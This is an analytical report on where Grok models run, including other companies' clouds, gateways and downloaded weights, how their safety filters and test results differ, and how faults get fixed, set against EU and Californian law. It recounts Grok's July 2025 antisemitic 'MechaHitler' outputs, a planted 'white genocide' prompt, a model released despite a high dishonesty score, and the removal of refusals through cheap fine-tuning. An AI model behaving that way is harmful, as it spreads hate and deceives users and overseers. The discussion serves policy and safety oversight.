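Snowflake announced Grok 4.6 as a preview "within Snowflake's perimeter". The company uses similar language for models that don't run on its own machines, so the phrase doesn't establish where Grok runs. Snowflake's *The question every enterprise CISO is asking* says the company passes requests for Claude, GPT and Gemini to endpoints on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but it doesn't mention Grok. If Snowflake handles Grok the same way, the filters would depend on which cloud it uses. Microsoft's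 would be on by default, while Amazon's might not be available.

Snowflake praises SpaceXAI's "safety stack" and its testing before and after release in its announcement, but doesn't say whether any of the stack is active on Snowflake. The system message in the sample code describes Grok as "a helpful business analyst" and includes no safety rules. A developer who copied the code would have to think of adding them, as with Microsoft's sample code for Grok 4.3.

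### OpenRouter, Vercel, Cloudflare and other gateways

SpaceXAI also lists OpenRouter, Vercel and Cloudflare as gateways for Grok 4.6. When a gateway forwards a call to xAI's API, xAI's safety prompt and any filter that covers the API can apply to that call.

Not every gateway sends its Grok traffic to xAI. One route in LLM Gateway's *Azure AI Foundry (Legacy) API*, which the company scheduled for retirement in November 2026, sent requests for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.1 Fast to Microsoft's cloud. xAI was named in the model's description but played no part in answering those requests.

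LLM Gateway also lists the "safety identifier" for this route as "not forwarded". This identifier is a code that lets the company running the model tell users apart without learning their names. Without it, Microsoft could see repeated requests for scam letters coming through the gateway, but it couldn't easily tell whether they came from one person or fifty. It would have to ask LLM Gateway or block the whole account.

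### The services side by side

| Service | Who runs Grok | Content filter | Safety warning about Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | On by default | Yes, for several versions |
| Copilot Studio | xAI | xAI's may apply, but Microsoft doesn't mention them | None, only a warning about reliability |
| Oracle | xAI, in an Oracle data centre | xAI's may apply, but Oracle doesn't mention them | None |
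| Google Cloud | Apparently Google | None mentioned | None |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Optional for Grok 4.6, but not available for Grok 4.3 | None |
| Databricks | Databricks, possibly through another cloud | None mentioned | General warning about mistakes |
| Snowflake | Not stated | None mentioned | None |

The last two columns cover what each company writes specifically about Grok. A service may have general filters that its Grok pages don't mention, so customers have reason to ask about filters when an entry is "none mentioned".

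### Why a test on one service doesn't settle another

SpaceXAI measured how well Grok 4.6 resists jailbreaks with its "production safeguards" in place. In a similar test of hacking requests, Grok 4.6 under its standard safeguards complied with 6.9% of those that were harmful or could serve both attack and defence. These results describe the model together with whatever surrounded it on SpaceXAI's servers. The company doesn't name the "deployment surfaces" that have its filters, or report how much the filters contributed. A customer of Amazon or Google therefore can't work out what the 6.9% figure would be without the filters.

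Settings unrelated to filters can also differ. SpaceXAI ran its safety tests on Grok 4.6 at high reasoning effort, but Amazon's default is low. Amazon also lets customers turn off reasoning in Grok 4.3. The effect on refusals is unknown, but xAI's honesty instruction for Grok 4 Fast worked much better when the model reasoned.

Services also differ in how much text the same model can accept. Grok 4.3 can take in 1 million tokens on Amazon's cloud and 200,000 on Google's, and LLM Gateway listed only 20,000 for its route through Microsoft. A jailbreak that relies on a very long text might fit on one service but not another.

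In SplxAI's tests, a basic system prompt accounted for nearly all of Grok 4's resistance to attack, so two services that differed only in their prompts could in principle differ greatly in their resistance to attack. Bad test results can also mislead, because Microsoft runs its public safety benchmark with its own filter off, while its customers normally have the filter on.

To compare hosts fairly, a tester would send the same requests to each, with no system message and the same reasoning effort. The tester would also have to count error messages separately from refusals, because an error usually comes from a filter, while a refusal in Grok's own words comes from its training or a prompt. A company that has already chosen a service can simply test Grok there, with the settings, prompt and filters its users will get.

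## Correcting a fault after the model has left xAI

When Grok runs on xAI's own servers, xAI can notice a fault, repair it and, if the repair fails, withdraw the model. Once the model runs elsewhere, the people who notice a fault, such as a company testing Grok on its chosen cloud, may not be able to fix it.

### What xAI changed in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, the Grok bot on X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and ran experiments to find which lines of the instructions caused them.

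xAI blamed the combination of three instructions for leading Grok to echo the extremism of the people it was talking to. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code and published a new prompt.

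| Date in 2025 | Where | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Bot on X | New lines tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid well-supported "politically incorrect" claims |
| 7 July | Bot on X | The old instructions return through the code update |
| 8 July | Bot on X | xAI pauses the bot's replies |
| 11 July | Bot on X | A new prompt tells Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and not to trust mainstream media blindly |
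| 15 July | Grok 4 | New lines tell Grok not to adopt the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and not to trust web pages about its own identity |

The last change dealt with two different faults. Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler joke. It also searched for Musk's opinions when people asked for its own. xAI corrected both with a few sentences, which Willison (2025) found in the company's public repository of prompts.

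That repository is incomplete. Willison noted that it never contained the three lines xAI blamed for the events of 8 July, so outsiders who read the published prompts had suspected the lines of 6 July instead. Accounts of the "politically incorrect" line also conflict. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI apparently removed it in mid-July, while The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI brought it back on 15 July. Both may be right, because the bot on X and Grok 4 had separate prompts. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes a time when xAI had deleted the line for Grok 3 but not for Grok 4.

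### The same fault on a cloud

xAI called the July fault "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If so, a copy of the model on another company's servers would not have had it. Microsoft had offered Grok 3 since May, and the bad update changed code for the bot on X, which Microsoft's customers didn't use.

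But the instructions explain only part of what happened. Three fairly mild lines shouldn't be enough to make a well-trained model praise Hitler. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, went too far in objecting that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Still, the weakness those lines exposed was probably in the weights, which a new prompt doesn't change.

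A copy on a cloud would therefore have the weakness without the bad instructions. If the housing association told its chatbot to match each tenant's tone so that it sounded friendly, a tenant who wrote racist abuse might get racist abuse back, for much the same reason as on X. xAI's correction wouldn't help, because it consisted of text on xAI's own servers.

Who could correct the chatbot depends on the service. In Oracle's data centres and in Copilot Studio, xAI runs the model, so it could presumably change the prompt. On Foundry or Bedrock, the host would have to add a prompt, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. The housing association could also rewrite its own instructions, which would probably be the quickest fix.

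If fixing the fault required new weights, xAI would have to train a corrected version and the host would have to install it. Grok 4.6 reached Foundry two weeks after its launch, and Grok 4 reached it almost twelve weeks after. An urgent correction might reach a host faster than a new model does, but no public example shows how fast.

The fault would also take longer to notice. The July posts were public, so thousands of people could see them within hours. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) notes that most AI use is private, which makes reports from outsiders less useful than on a social network. On a cloud, perhaps only the abusive tenant and the association would see the chatbot's replies, and xAI would learn of them only if somebody told it.

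### The same fault in downloaded weights

With Grok 2.5, every holder of the weights would have to hear about the fault, obtain a correction and install it. If a new prompt were enough, xAI could publish one for holders to paste in. If the weights needed changing, each holder would have to download about 500 gigabytes again. Anyone who had made a compressed or fine-tuned version would have to remake it from the corrected weights, and its users would have to replace their copies.

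Companies would have a reason to apply a correction, since a racist chatbot drives away customers. But if the fault is that Grok helps with fraud too readily, a swindler who downloaded it for that purpose would have no reason to apply the correction and could ignore it. xAI could end his licence, but that wouldn't delete his copy. It could also take down its download page, which would keep the model from some newcomers but wouldn't affect existing copies or re-uploads.

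### What xAI's frameworks promise

xAI has published general promises about monitoring and response in two recent safety frameworks, one dated 30 December 2025 and the other, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June 2026. (The company has changed its name since. In October, Musk agreed to turn SpaceXAI into SpaceXSI after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported.)

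| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers "heightened safeguards" | Requests that risk large-scale violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or major attacks on infrastructure | Requests that show intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction |
| Monitoring | Internal alerts, staff tests and public comments on X | The same, plus reports from staff, users and other companies |
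| Accounts involved in an incident | xAI "may" revoke access | xAI "may" revoke access |
| A system too dangerous to leave running | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily |
| Authorities | xAI "may" notify the police | xAI will send an incident report where the law requires one |
| Numerical limits for release | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered, under 1 in 2 lies on MASK | None among the criteria for accepting risk |

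xAI doesn't define heightened safeguards in either version. The examples it gives are mostly refusals, such as declining to help make a chemical weapon. It also writes that its "models" apply these safeguards, not its servers. Taken literally, that would include a copy of Grok 2.5 on a stranger's computer, where only trained refusals could do the job.

Neither framework mentions open weights, model downloads, or clouds that host Grok. The closest passage is the June version's list of people who may report problems, which includes "downstream modifiers, downstream providers and other third parties". A downstream modifier is someone who changes a model that another company made, which could include a person who fine-tunes Grok 2.5. That person can contact xAI, but xAI doesn't commit to sending anything back. In the June version, xAI also writes that it considers a model's "release and distribution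 strategy" when choosing safeguards, but it doesn't describe how they would differ for a model it gives away.

In a June addition, xAI writes that it may monitor software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use its models. This might reveal a public version of Grok 2.5 without its refusals, or malware written with it. But the responses xAI lists, revoking accounts and shutting systems down, work only on systems it controls, so they wouldn't affect downloaded copies.

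### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model as a download, through an API or through a cloud service counts as putting it on the market. xAI should therefore remain the provider of Grok when Microsoft hosts it or someone downloads it.

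A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The duty to inform is the most useful for a company using Grok on a cloud, because it entitles the company to know what the model can't safely do.

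Providers of open-source models don't have to write the documentation or appoint a representative. Grok-1 may qualify for this exemption because it has an Apache licence. Grok 2.5 probably doesn't, because the Commission requires a licence that lets people freely use, modify and share the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* summarises this as a requirement that the licence have no commercial restrictions, and Grok 2.5's licence has several.

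Providers of models with "systemic risk", open or not, have stricter duties. They must test the models against attacks, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

xAI hasn't published that figure for Grok 2.5, but a rough estimate is possible. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. With 115 billion active parameters, Grok 2.5 would cross the line at about 14.5 trillion tokens. In a disclosure attached to its December framework, xAI writes that its training datasets contain "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens", so the model could be on either side. The current Grok models are much more likely to be above it, and xAI borrows terms for its June framework from the EU's code of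 practice for such models.

Whether xAI must already meet these duties for Grok 2.5 also depends on when the model came onto the market. The duties began on 2 August 2025, three weeks before xAI released the Grok 2.5 weights, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. xAI was offering Grok 2 in 2024. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says that a provider's later work on a model never creates a new one. xAI could therefore argue that Grok 2.5 is an old model and that it has eight months left to comply. The Commission could reply that the released version had never been available before. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such a question.

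People who modify a model rarely take on any of these duties. They become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and even then they must document only their own changes. If nobody knows the original figure, as with Grok 2.5, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

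Removing refusals takes far less training than even the lower limit. By the same rule of thumb, that limit allows about 48 billion tokens of further training on Grok 2.5, while the long attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million. Someone who removes Grok 2.5's refusals and publishes the result would probably not count as a provider, though other laws may still apply. Adding a filter or a prompt doesn't make Microsoft a provider, since neither involves training.

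### Duties under Californian law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, instead requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). A large developer is one that has revenue above $500 million and trains models with more than a set amount of computation. xAI says its December framework complies with the law.

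According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers must also publish a report on a new model, which can be part of its model card, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. A state office takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

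The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 2.5 would have needed about 145 trillion training tokens to reach that, well beyond the amounts xAI describes, so the law almost certainly doesn't cover it. The law probably does cover the newest Grok models, even on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, because the duties belong to the developer. The July posts would hardly have triggered those duties, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

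A law that enforces a company's own safety framework is only as strict as that framework. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, breaking a safety policy it had published a week earlier, according to The Information, which credits the watchdog AI Lab Watch with the discovery. The policy required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, but xAI's model card reported 71.9% for the new model. Had SB 53 been in effect, California could have fined xAI for this breach. But xAI's June 2026 framework no longer sets that limit, and its statement that xAI "may" shut a system down would be hard to violate.

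| Duty | Grok 2.5, downloaded | Current Grok models on a cloud |
|---|---|---|
| EU: copyright policy and training summary | Yes, perhaps only from August 2027 | Yes |
| EU: documentation | Probably, from the same date | Yes |
| EU: duties for systemic risk | Uncertain | Very probably |
| California: follow a published framework | Almost certainly not | Probably |

SpaceX named both laws as risks for xAI when it filed to sell shares in May 2026, as MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports. But the laws mostly require xAI to test, document and report, and even an order to withdraw Grok 2.5 wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

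### Quick repair against a stable copy

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can correct it for everyone within hours by making one edit, which is the main argument for keeping it there. But the developer can introduce faults just as quickly, and xAI's own update had caused the July fault. Earlier changes to Grok had also caused faults. In May 2025, according to The Decoder, an employee acting alone added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt, and Grok repeated it to the public until xAI disabled it. In February, according to PolitiFact, X users had found that somebody had manipulated Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it wouldn't name Musk.

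Edits can also change a model in less noticeable ways. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts xAI had published at different times. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A version for businesses that ran without these prompts gave more neutral answers. People using the bot on X that week could not opt out of xAI's latest edit.

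Someone who downloaded Grok 2.5 has the same model today as in August 2025. A researcher can repeat a test a year later knowing that the model hasn't changed, and can see every word it receives. The Times could do only part of this because it depended on xAI's service and on the prompts xAI chose to publish. Those prompts didn't include the lines xAI later blamed.

Whether a stable copy or central control is better depends on where the fault comes from. A stable copy protects its owner against bad edits by the developer, which caused Grok's best-known failures in 2025. It doesn't fix a fault in the weights, such as a willingness to help with serious crime. Central control is much better for that kind of fault, because the people who most need to install the correction benefit from leaving the fault in place.

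If a company runs its chatbot on Grok through Foundry, a careless edit to the bot on X doesn't affect it, and Microsoft can still act if the model turns out to be dangerous. But Microsoft, instead of xAI, can then change the chatbot's instructions. When Microsoft added its own safety prompt to Grok 4.1, customers couldn't read it or turn it off.
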